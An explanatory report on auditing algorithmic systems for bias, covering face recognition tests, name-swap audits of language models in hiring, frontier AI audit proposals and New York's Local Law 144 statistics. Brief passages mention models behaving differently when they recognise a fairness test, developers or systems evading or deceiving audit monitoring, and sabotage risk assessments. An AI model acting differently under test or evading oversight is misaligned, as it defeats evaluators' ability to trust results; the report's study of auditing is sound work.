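NIST gives the example of a gallery with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. If two women falsely match once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million, then a search for a woman goes wrong 20 per cent of the time and a search for a man 0.8 per cent of the time, although women are the minority. NIST's real gallery held more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women, so it warns readers not to apply the rates to other galleries. (Some algorithms also search in ways that do not follow the formula.)

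Critics have complained that NIST's photographs are too good to represent real life. NIST replies that the complaint confuses missed matches with false positives. Poor photographs do cause missed matches, and can cause more of them for some groups, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin or points up at a tall person. But false positive rates differ between groups even in excellent photographs, mainly because developers have not trained the algorithms on diverse enough faces. NIST concedes that nobody has fully worked out whether poor photographs widen or narrow the gap in false positives.

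This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks better cameras would remove the bias, but it doesn't tell a police force its own error rate. Grother (2026), who works on these tests at NIST, says in the June slides *Face Recognition* that a search with a recent leading algorithm will always succeed if the person is in the gallery, the gallery photograph is not too old, and the new image is unaltered and reasonably clear. He lists demographics among the caveats. Outside those conditions, the results get worse quickly. One algorithm missed 15.5 per cent of girls and 22.3 per cent of boys whose gallery photographs had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. Very small images can also produce high scores for two different people, so a blurred still from a security camera may lead to a false match as well as a missed one.

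### British tests of police face recognition

British police use Cognitec's facial recognition software to search the Police National Database for people who appear in footage from crimes. In December 2025 the government published the results of a test of this software, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, photographed 401 volunteers, most of them from acting agencies, and placed one picture of each among about 180,000 police custody photographs.

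With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. That result says nothing about people who aren't in the database, for whom software with no threshold always returns somebody. The laboratory therefore also ran 3,914 searches with the volunteer's own picture removed:

| Threshold | True matches found | False positives: white | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
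| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.90 the software produces no false positives, so an auditor who looked only at false positives would report no bias. But it also misses more true matches, finding 98 per cent of Asian volunteers, 91 per cent of white volunteers and 87 per cent of Black volunteers. At 0.80 the false positive rate for Black people is more than 100 times the rate for white people, though this ratio is rough because the white figure seems to be based on a single volunteer. At 0.70 the ratio falls to about four, but the gap between the two rates in percentage points is at its widest.

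Police forces have an interest in a low threshold because it gives them more leads. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that officials had known of the bias for over a year, and that forces got a measure against the bias overturned after complaining that the measure produced fewer potential suspects. People in the database have no say in the threshold, but a false positive can make them suspects in a crime they had nothing to do with. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests by March 2026 in the United States, where police use similar searches.

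The government had already chosen a replacement from the company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the replacement did far better on the same photographs. At thresholds from 3,052 to 3,981 on Idemia's scale, it found every true match and made no false ones, so there was no gap between groups. Gaps reappeared outside that range. At 7,727, for example, it found 97.4 per cent of true matches for Asian people, 95.2 per cent for white people and 92.5 per cent for Black people.

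A perfect score is partly a sign that the test has become too easy. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well framed, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Real searches typically start with images from CCTV, dashcams, doorbells, phones or social media, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The laboratory warns that police may need a different threshold for images of different quality, so the range it found safe might not be safe in use.

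The test gallery was also small. The Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, over 100 times as many. If false positives grew in proportion to the gallery's size, as in NIST's formula, the Cognitec software's overall rate of 0.2 per cent at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to about one search in five. This is only a rough guide, because the real database has a different mix of people and the software may not follow the formula. The laboratory also did not test the officers who review the matches, though they are part of the system that decides who becomes a suspect. The Home Office says it will also use other evidence to choose the settings, and will monitor the results.

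### What the EU AI Act asks for

Besides "appropriate" accuracy, Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life. The system's maker must state its level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires the maker to test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance and suited to its intended purpose.

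The Act sets no numerical thresholds for accuracy. It tells the European Commission to work with specialist bodies to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and leaves the details to technical standards. A maker that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement, so whoever drafts the standard has a lot of influence over what counts as "appropriate" accuracy.

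Progress has been slow. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a set of standards, including one on accuracy, by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 they sped up their procedures, hoping to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026, and released the first draft, on quality management, for public comment. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

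Even a finished standard will have to cover both hiring tools and exam software, so it will probably tell makers how to choose and report a measure but let them decide what score is good enough. The maker of a sepsis model might then declare an AUROC of 0.92 without giving the model's precision at a hospital like Michigan's. Buyers and auditors will still need a benchmark made for the specific application.

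### Specific benchmarks against general ones

Such benchmarks take a lot of resources to build. The British laboratory needed 401 consenting volunteers, several cameras and access to police photographs. It notes that a smaller group would have made real differences harder to detect, but even this group included only 60 Black women.

These benchmarks also go out of date. The tested version of Cognitec's software dates from 2020, and the company has since updated it several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The photographs date from 2022, and the National Physical Laboratory (2026) used them again to test software from the company Corsight. The more often a test set is used, the greater the risk that developers will learn how to score well on it and train their software to do so. NIST guards against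 this by keeping its photographs secret and running the algorithms itself. Hospitals face a milder version of the problem, because they tune the sepsis model on their own patients. Dutta and colleagues dealt with it by training on patients from early 2023 and testing on patients from 2024.

General benchmarks avoid much of the expense because one test can serve every buyer. NIST's benchmarks are free to enter, run regularly, and let buyers compare many products on the same photographs. No hospital or police force could make that comparison alone, and two forces that each built their own test could not compare their results. But a good rank on a general test is weak evidence of how well a product will work in a particular use. This applies to language models with high scores in science or coding as well as to face recognition.

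It makes sense to use a general benchmark to draw up a shortlist and a specific one to decide whether to switch the product on. The specific test can be smaller than those in the published studies. A hospital needs roughly 90 true cases to estimate sensitivity to within about ten percentage points either way. If 2 per cent of patients develop sepsis, it can find that many in the records of about 4,600 patients, without recruiting volunteers. In the Boston study, the two smallest hospitals together had 102 cases in less than six months.

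## Auditing general-purpose models that have no single application

A hospital can test a sepsis model on its own patients because the model does only one job. Customers use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for many jobs, including screening CVs, summarising medical notes, writing software and answering complaints. Nobody can decide for all these uses at once which population to test on, what threshold to set and how serious each kind of error is, and the developer will never hear about many of the uses. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* gives the difficulty of predicting how people will use a system as one reason AI assessment remains an unsolved problem.

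Leaving all the testing to customers would not work either. Thousands of products may depend on one model, and the companies that sell those products usually can't find out how the developer trained the model.

### Three layers of audit

Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, propose dividing the work between three audits:

| Audit | What the auditor examines | What the auditor can establish | What the auditor can't establish |
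|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The developer's procedures, records and division of responsibilities | Whether the developer manages risks properly, documents how it built the model and has people who answer for failures | How well a particular model works |
| Model | The model and its training data, before release | How the model does on general tests of performance, robustness, security and truthfulness | Whether a product built on the model treats people fairly |
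| Application | One product, its purpose and its effects on people | Whether the use is lawful, respects the model's known limits and harms particular groups | Whether other products have the same fault |

Each auditor needs the others' results. The application auditor uses the model auditor's report on a model's weaknesses to decide what to look for. Records of a product's mistakes go back to the developer, and the governance auditor checks that the developer uses them.

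Mökander and colleagues accept that a model could do well on a truthfulness test of 817 questions from 38 fields and still be unreliable in a specialised field. They also doubt that someone auditing a model can say much about discrimination, because what counts as unjust treatment depends on the situation and the country. The auditor might find that the training data is skewed, but would not see who fails to get a job as a result.

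Suppose a vendor builds a CV-screening tool on a language model and sells it to a chain of shops. A governance auditor could check whether the model's developer allows it to be used for hiring, and how the developer responds when customers report bias. A model auditor could test how well the model handles CVs in unusual formats. Only an application auditor would test the whole tool, with the vendor's instructions, the chain's job advertisements and its real applicants.

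### Sending the same résumé under different names

Researchers have adapted the old experiment with made-up résumés to language models. They send the model a job advertisement and a résumé, tell it to act as a hiring manager, and ask whether the candidate should get an interview. Then they start a new conversation and send the same résumé under a name that Americans associate with a different race or sex. A human recruiter who received both might notice the trick, but the model has no memory of the earlier conversation. The researchers can repeat the test thousands of times at little cost.

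Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models in this way. They used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, with four pairs of candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex. Only pairs in which the model gave different answers affect the result:

gap = (pairs where only the white-named candidate advances − pairs where only the Black-named candidate advances) / all pairs

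For GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names. An earlier experiment with human recruiters at 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction.

The other 13 models were newer, and none clearly favoured white names. Seven favoured Black names by more than chance could plausibly explain, even allowing for the number of models tested. The largest gap was 3.0 points, for a small Llama model from Meta. A larger Llama model released four months later had no detectable gap, so an audit of "Llama" would mean little unless the auditor named the version. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern for sex. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while most of the newer models favoured women. They describe this as a reversal between generations, but only one model represents the older generation.

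### What realistic details change

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tests whether a model that passes a simple fairness test stays fair in conditions closer to real recruitment. The researchers used real IT résumés and always told the models not to discriminate. In the simple test, four freely downloadable models showed racial gaps of about 2 per cent or less.

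The researchers then added an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in interview rates for the model Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 per cent in favour of Black candidates. Three leading commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google developed gaps of 6 to 9 per cent when they had to answer only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, then came back when the instructions also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 per cent and always favoured Black and female candidates.

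Meta's description of itself includes phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds. When Karvonen and Marks removed those phrases, the gaps stayed about the same size, so the phrases probably don't explain the result.

Removing names did not eliminate the bias either. The researchers took anonymous résumés and added membership of an alumni network, either at a historically Black college such as Howard or at a mostly white one such as Georgetown. The models favoured the candidates from the Black colleges. An auditor could not have found the bias by reading the models' explanations. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which one commercial model's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, and the model's reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

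These tests were still simpler than real hiring. Most left out a detailed job description, and they compared only Black with white candidates and men with women. But they show that an employer can't rely on a test that found no bias if the test left out the employer's own instructions and job advertisements.

### Why the studies disagree

Three other studies add to the confusion. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on candidates for 177 occupations. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) sent five recent models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medicine.

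| Study | How the model learns who the candidate is | What the model decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Yes or no to a phone interview | Older model favours white names by 2.1 points; newer ones favour Black names by up to 3.0 points or show no clear gap |
| Karvonen and Marks | Name or college | Yes or no to an interview | Gaps of up to 12 per cent in favour of Black and female candidates |
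| Wang and colleagues | A direct statement of race, sex or disability | Whether to hire | Women chosen 13 per cent more often, Black candidates 8 per cent more often, disabled candidates 6 per cent less often |
| Keita and colleagues | Name, title, pronouns, memberships and descriptive words | Salary | Estimates 1.0 to 2.8 per cent higher for men |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Name | A rating, a yes or no, or a ranking | No gap large enough to rule out chance |

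Some of these results are compatible. A model could invite more women to interviews and still suggest paying them less, so an auditor who checked only one of these decisions would miss how the model treats women in the other.

The models differ too, partly because of how their developers train them. Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after the later training that teaches them to follow instructions and respect social norms. This training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large, and more than doubled the disadvantage for disabled candidates. It also made qualifications affect the models' decisions far more. Human employers still treat disabled applicants much worse than the models do, giving them 41 per cent fewer positive responses in past experiments. But the increased disadvantage after training is a good reason to include disability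 in audits of hiring tools.

Audit results also depend on how researchers signal a candidate's identity. Keita and colleagues gave the women's résumés words such as "empathetic" and the men's words such as "decisive", reflecting how people often describe women and men. When they used the same words for both sexes on 300 résumés, the man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert. Much of the original gap therefore came from the adjectives. The title of *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) points to the same problem.

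The wording of a job advertisement can change the direction of a model's racial bias. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), inclusive language led models to favour non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit led them to favour white ones.

Finally, most of the gaps are so small that details of the experiment can outweigh them. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference they measured. In one check, new wording seemed to put Black candidates at a disadvantage, but they then noticed that the Black and white names had been attached to different applications, and the effect vanished when the applications were the same. Their main result is reassuring about recent models, but it rests on only 12 basic profiles in each field, and they could not rule out small disadvantages in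 lending and medicine. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and these models described an obvious comparison of names as a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time.

Even a real gap may not break the rule an employer has to follow. If a tool picks women 13 per cent more often than men, the impact ratio is 1 / 1.13 = 0.88, which is above the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. A 12-point gap would satisfy the rule if the rates were 90 and 78 per cent (0.87) but not if they were 50 and 38 per cent (0.76). These experiments also compare candidates with identical qualifications, whereas real applicants differ, so an employer still needs its own records to know its actual selection rates. The name test is a useful additional check for unequal treatment of equally qualified candidates.

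### What the developer and the employer each control

Karvonen and Marks also found a way to reduce the bias. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and they identified the patterns in those numbers that track race and sex. They adjusted the numbers to a neutral midpoint while the model was running. This brought the gaps below 2.5 per cent in every test, but lowered the model's scores on a test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points.

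Only the developer, or a company running a freely downloadable model on its own computers, can do this, because it requires altering the model's internal workings. An employer that rents a commercial model over the internet can change its instructions, but instructions failed in the realistic tests. The developer doesn't see the careers page and job advertisements that bring out the bias, so the two companies would need each other's help to find and repair the fault.

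This makes it hard to say who is responsible. Mökander and colleagues argue that developers remain answerable for risks they could reasonably foresee, even when somebody else builds the product. They want developers to state which uses they allow, and application auditors to check that each product keeps to them. American courts are now considering the responsibility of vendors that come between the developer and the organization using the product. In June 2026, according to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to employers, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated.

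In their three-layer proposal, Mökander and colleagues would require governance and model audits of every developer, but not governance audits of the companies that build products on a model, because there are too many of them. They would also use application audits more selectively, which is a weakness because they regard these audits as the best place to find discrimination. New York's Local Law 144 partly fills this gap for hiring by requiring an audit of the tool itself, but a company can use a language model for many other purposes without any such requirement.

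### Auditing the developer as an organisation

Since 2023, many proposals have focused on the companies that build the most capable models. *Frontier AI Auditing* covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. Auditors would use confidential information to verify a company's safety and security claims and to judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

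The proposal sets out four categories of risk:

- Intentional misuse, such as using a model to carry out cyberattacks or develop weapons.
- Unintended behaviour, such as a system permanently deleting important files.
- Information security, including theft of the model or of users' data.
- Emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

The auditors would look at the whole company because an accurate verdict on one model can give a false impression of the rest of the company. A developer may have a well-protected public chatbot and a riskier model that only its staff use. It may change a filter or connect the model to new tools after the audit. It may also guard its public service carefully but store the model where a thief could copy it and use it without those safeguards.

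An audit of this kind can be brief or very thorough, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on it:

| Level | Time and access | Example of what an auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; tests of several versions of a system, and a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Practices that differ from the documents, undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
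| AAL-2 | Several months; extensive documents, staff interviews and some access to the model's internal workings | The auditor got the same results as the company's own tests, and the company followed its release rules this time | Problems outside the auditor's samples, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access and continuous monitoring | The company has not secretly trained any model above an agreed size | Deception that interferes with the monitoring itself |
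| AAL-4 | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections and checks on the computer hardware | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

A higher level of assurance means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion, but it doesn't mean the developer is safer. An auditor could establish with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

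The January 2026 proposal described AAL-1 as achievable and counted only a few recent reviews as examples, including an assessment by the evaluation organisation METR of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. It projected that AAL-2 would become practical during the first half of 2026 if companies invested in it, and recommended it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It described AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet technically or organisationally feasible, though they might become so in 2027 if serious investment began soon. It roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year.

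GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, reports that chief executives of some frontier companies have since committed to going beyond occasional tests by hosting outside evaluators with access much like an employee's. GovAI recommends that these evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months.

### Whether safety audits crowd out fairness

Critics worry that audits of developers will draw attention away from ordinary harms such as unfair rejections. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people. The proposals give grounds for this concern. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts biased outputs as unintended behaviour only if they risk large-scale harm, and it does not cover companies that only use someone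 else's model. GovAI wants the first embedded assessments to cover the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the agents' security controls and permissions, and whether models behave as intended. An auditor could assess all of this thoroughly without examining how a shop's hiring tool treats applicants.

Developers give bias less attention than they once did. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues scored the detail in 186 reports that developers published with their model releases, on a scale from 0 to 3. The average score for bias fell from 1.4 in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025. It recovered to 1.09 in the next quarter, but that average covers only 11 models. An employee of one commercial developer told them that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company played it down because of the political climate.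 Outside researchers covered bias in much more detail.

This decline began before frontier audits existed, so the audits can't have caused it. But it suggests that companies readily drop work on fairness when nobody requires it.

The frontier proposal defends its focus on developers by arguing that one improvement to a model can benefit every product built on it. It also calls for separate checks on particular industries and uses, and argues that an audit of a product can't be fully credible unless somebody has audited the underlying model. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the proposal treats fairness as unimportant. But it doesn't provide the money or people for the other checks, and the proposal itself lists a rapid increase in the number of auditors among the most urgent needs. It is still unknown whether safety audits would take resources from fairness audits.

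Audits of developers could make fairness easier to check. The name test results changed from one version of a model to the next, so an employer needs to know when the model behind its hiring tool has changed. An auditor inside the developer could verify that it tells customers about such changes, and the employer could then repeat its test.

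## Getting the data for a bias audit

To calculate a hiring tool's real selection rates, an auditor needs to know who applied, what the tool did with each application, and each applicant's race and sex. Employers usually have the first two but often lack the data on race and sex. This gap matters in New York City, where Local Law 144 has required covered employers to publish their selection rates since July 2023.

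### What the law asks auditors to calculate

The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), sets out detailed requirements that differ for tools that select applicants and tools that score them. For a selection tool, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. For a scoring tool, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scored above the median. In both cases, the impact ratio is again the group's rate divided by the highest rate of any group.

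In one of the department's examples, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48 per cent) and 555 of 1,181 women (47 per cent), so the impact ratio for women is 0.98. The auditor repeats the calculation for seven racial and ethnic groups, then for the 14 combinations of sex and those groups. The combinations can reveal the kind of bias that worried de Zwart in Amsterdam. The audit must also include the number of people left out because their race or sex was unknown.

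Comparing scoring rates at the median can miss a large gap in interview rates if the employer interviews far fewer than half the applicants. Suppose 500 men and 500 women take a test, and 260 men and 240 women score above the median. The scoring rates are 52 and 48 per cent, a ratio of 0.92. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, 65 men and 35 women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.54.

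### The four-fifths rule

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Readers tend to compare the published ratios with 0.8 because of the four-fifths rule. That rule comes from guidelines that four US federal agencies adopted in 1978, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on discrimination at work.

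The official text, EEOC (2024), qualifies the rule. A ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of "adverse impact", but it may not be if the numbers are small and the difference could be due to chance, or if a recruiting campaign attracted unusual applicants. A ratio above 0.8 can still be evidence if the gap is both statistically and practically significant. An employer can justify a procedure that has an adverse impact by showing that it is a valid way to choose people for the job.

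Under the guidelines, the federal agencies look first at the whole hiring process. If it has no adverse impact overall, they usually leave its separate steps alone. A Local Law 144 audit covers only the tool. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.7 might therefore satisfy the agencies if its interviews offset the disparity. If a tool has a ratio of 1.0 but the employer's interviewers reject most women, the audit won't show those rejections.

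The federal rule may not last. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the guidelines are unconstitutional. It objected that they make employers liable for unequal results regardless of intent, which pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Its main example was New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it.

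The opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still face claims over unequal results, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). But the EEOC has sent the White House a plan to withdraw the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review gives January 2027 as the projected effective date and notes that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines.

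New York's formula would survive because it is in the city's own rule. The Justice Department's objection is also weaker against Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish a ratio but not to change it. However, the city takes its racial categories from the EEO-1, a federal form on which companies report their workers' race and sex. In July, the EEOC proposed abolishing the form (EEOC, 2026). *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (Hsu, 2026) reports that the commission voted 2–1 in December to end the data collection. The city may therefore need to write its own list of groups. Auditors could lose more if the guidelines are eliminated, because they also call for employers to keep records of how their selection procedures affect each group.

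### What employers have published

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues published the most thorough study of these audits, *Auditing the Audits*, in 2025. They spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting each tool and type of job as a separate audit. Employers have wide latitude to decide whether the law covers their tools, so the published audits may not be typical.

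At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. Gerchick and colleagues cite an earlier study of 13 reports in which 96 per cent of 386 ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because a single audit can contain more than 20 ratios.

It is hard to know what the low ratios mean, partly because readers often can't tell whose applicants the auditor counted. The law lets employers that use the same tool share an audit based on their combined records. An employer that has already used the tool must contribute its own data, but the rule sets no minimum share. Here are some invented figures:

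| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Large employer | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 0.96 |
| Both together | 550 of 1,100 (50%) | 510 of 1,100 (46%) | 0.93 |

The small employer could comply with the law by posting the combined ratio of 0.93. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted audits of HireVue tools with identical results, and thought the companies probably shared some of the underlying analyses. Combining records is a reasonable way to get enough applicants from small groups, but readers also need the employer's own figures.

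The rule allows auditors to use test data if there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, but it does not define that term. Test data appeared in 16 per cent of the reports, and the researchers could not identify the type of data in another 9 per cent. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Because random scores do not depend on the tool, in a large sample they will give every group a ratio close to 1 no matter how biased the tool is. In another case, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

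### When applicants' race or sex is unknown

Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83 per cent of the audits, and in several it was missing for far more people than it was known for. The auditor leaves these people out of the calculation, so the published ratio describes only the people whose group is known. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how wrong such a ratio could be. Suppose a group has n known applicants, the tool selected k of them, and x other applicants are of unknown race. The group's rate is lowest if all x belong to it and the tool rejected them all, and highest if all x belong to it and the tool selected them all:

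k / (n + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (k + x) / (n + x)

For example, if a tool selected 40 of a group's 100 known applicants and the top group's rate is 50 per cent, the reported impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. But if another 50 applicants are of unknown race, the group's true rate could be as low as 40 / 150 (27 per cent), with all 50 in the group and none selected, or as high as 90 / 150 (60 per cent), with all 50 in the group and all selected. The ratio could therefore lie between 0.53 and 1.2. A ratio above 1 means that this group, not the supposed top group, had the highest rate.

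These limits are extreme because the same 50 people can't all belong to every group, and because the calculation keeps the top group's rate fixed. The researchers also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants are split among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. If the group in the example makes up a fifth of the known applicants, 10 of the 50 unknown people would belong to it. Its rate would then be between 40 / 110 and 50 / 110, and the ratio between 0.73 and 0.91.

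The share of impact ratios in the published audits with a lower limit below 0.8 falls from 70 per cent under the extreme assumption to 28 per cent under the milder one. Neither figure is an estimate of how many tools break the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues preferred the extreme assumption because their reading of earlier research suggested that the milder one was unlikely to hold.

An auditor can often narrow the range by using the number of unknown applicants the tool selected, which the employer already has. If the tool selected 25 of the 50, the worst case is that the 25 rejected people belong to the group and the 25 selected people don't. The group's rate would then be 40 / 125, for a ratio of 0.64. In the opposite case, the group's rate would be 65 / 125, for a ratio of 1.04. The law does not require auditors to report the number of unknown applicants selected, but Gerchick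 and colleagues recommend it.

### How much could be chance

Complete records do not remove all the uncertainty. An employer's log may show exactly what happened to last year's applicants, but the employer also wants to know how the tool will treat next year's. A slightly different set of people would have produced slightly different rates. If the two groups have selection rates p₁ and p₂ and contain n₁ and n₂ people, a standard approximation is:

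95% interval = impact ratio × e^(±1.96s), where s = √[(1 − p₁) / (n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂) / (n₂p₂)]

With 200 people in each group and rates of 40 and 50 per cent, s is √(0.0075 + 0.005), or about 0.11. The reported ratio is 0.8, but the interval runs from about 0.64 to 1.00, so the data is compatible with a severe disparity or with almost none. The interval narrows slowly as the groups grow:

| People in each group | Number selected in each | 95% interval for a ratio of 0.8 |
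|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 and 10 | 0.40 to 1.60 |
| 200 | 80 and 100 | 0.64 to 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 800 and 1,000 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| 20,000 | 8,000 and 10,000 | 0.78 to 0.82 |

Comparing many small groups with whichever one did best makes false alarms much more likely. Suppose an employer tosses a coin to decide on each applicant, and there are 14 groups of 50 applicants. The luckiest group will typically have a selection rate of about 62 per cent, and four-fifths of that is just under 50 per cent. On average, about six of the other 13 groups will fall below that threshold, even though every applicant had the same chance. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, found in simulations that the rule often gave false alarms when the groups did not differ. Some of the low ratios in New York's audits are therefore probably due to chance.

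The city's rule lets the auditor leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This is a poor way to deal with small groups, because the margin of error depends on the number of people in a group, not their share of the total. In one of the department's examples, an auditor could leave out 41 Native American applicants because they are only 1.6 per cent of the pool. In another, the auditor would have to include eight Pacific Islanders because they are 4.8 per cent of a smaller pool. Two of the four women in that group scored above the median, which gives the women an impact ratio of 0.67. If a third had, the ratio would have been 1.00.

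In a pool of 100,000 people, by contrast, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900. That is enough people to narrow an estimated ratio of 0.8 to a range of about 0.76 to 0.85 if the top group is much larger. Gerchick and colleagues found that the exclusion often removed the ratios for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. The auditor still has to publish an excluded group's size and rate, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves.

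A minimum number of people would be a better rule, and auditors could publish an uncertainty interval beside each ratio. When numbers are too small, the federal guidelines suggest looking at results over a longer period or from similar uses elsewhere. This supports combining data, provided that the tool and how employers use it have stayed the same.

### Asking people, or guessing from names and addresses

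The simplest way to learn applicants' race, sex or disability is to ask them. Some will refuse, perhaps because they fear the answer will count against them. If the people who expect discrimination are the least willing to answer, the data will have the most gaps for the groups the audit most needs to cover. Employers can encourage answers by explaining why they ask and keeping the answers away from recruiters.

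Auditors can also estimate race from names and addresses. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on surnames with figures on who lives in each area:

chance of belonging to a group ∝ share of people with the surname who belong to the group × share of the group who live in the area

Suppose 60 per cent of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and 40 per cent to group B. One in 10,000 members of A lives in the applicant's neighbourhood, compared with three in 10,000 members of B. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its neighbourhood rate gives a ratio of 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 3, or 1 to 2, so the chance that the applicant belongs to B is two-thirds. The auditor can then count the applicant as two-thirds of a person in B and one-third of a person in A.

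The method works badly for people whose surname came from a spouse of another race, or who live where few others of their race do. It also can't identify disabled people. Misclassifying people usually makes a tool look fairer than it is. If two groups of 200 people have selection rates of 50 and 40 per cent, and a random fifth of each is put in the wrong group, the measured rates become 48 and 42 per cent and the impact ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.88. Errors that are not random can distort the result in either direction. An auditor can check for this by applying the method to people who did state their race. These estimates are better for deciding where to investigate than for certifying that a tool is fair.

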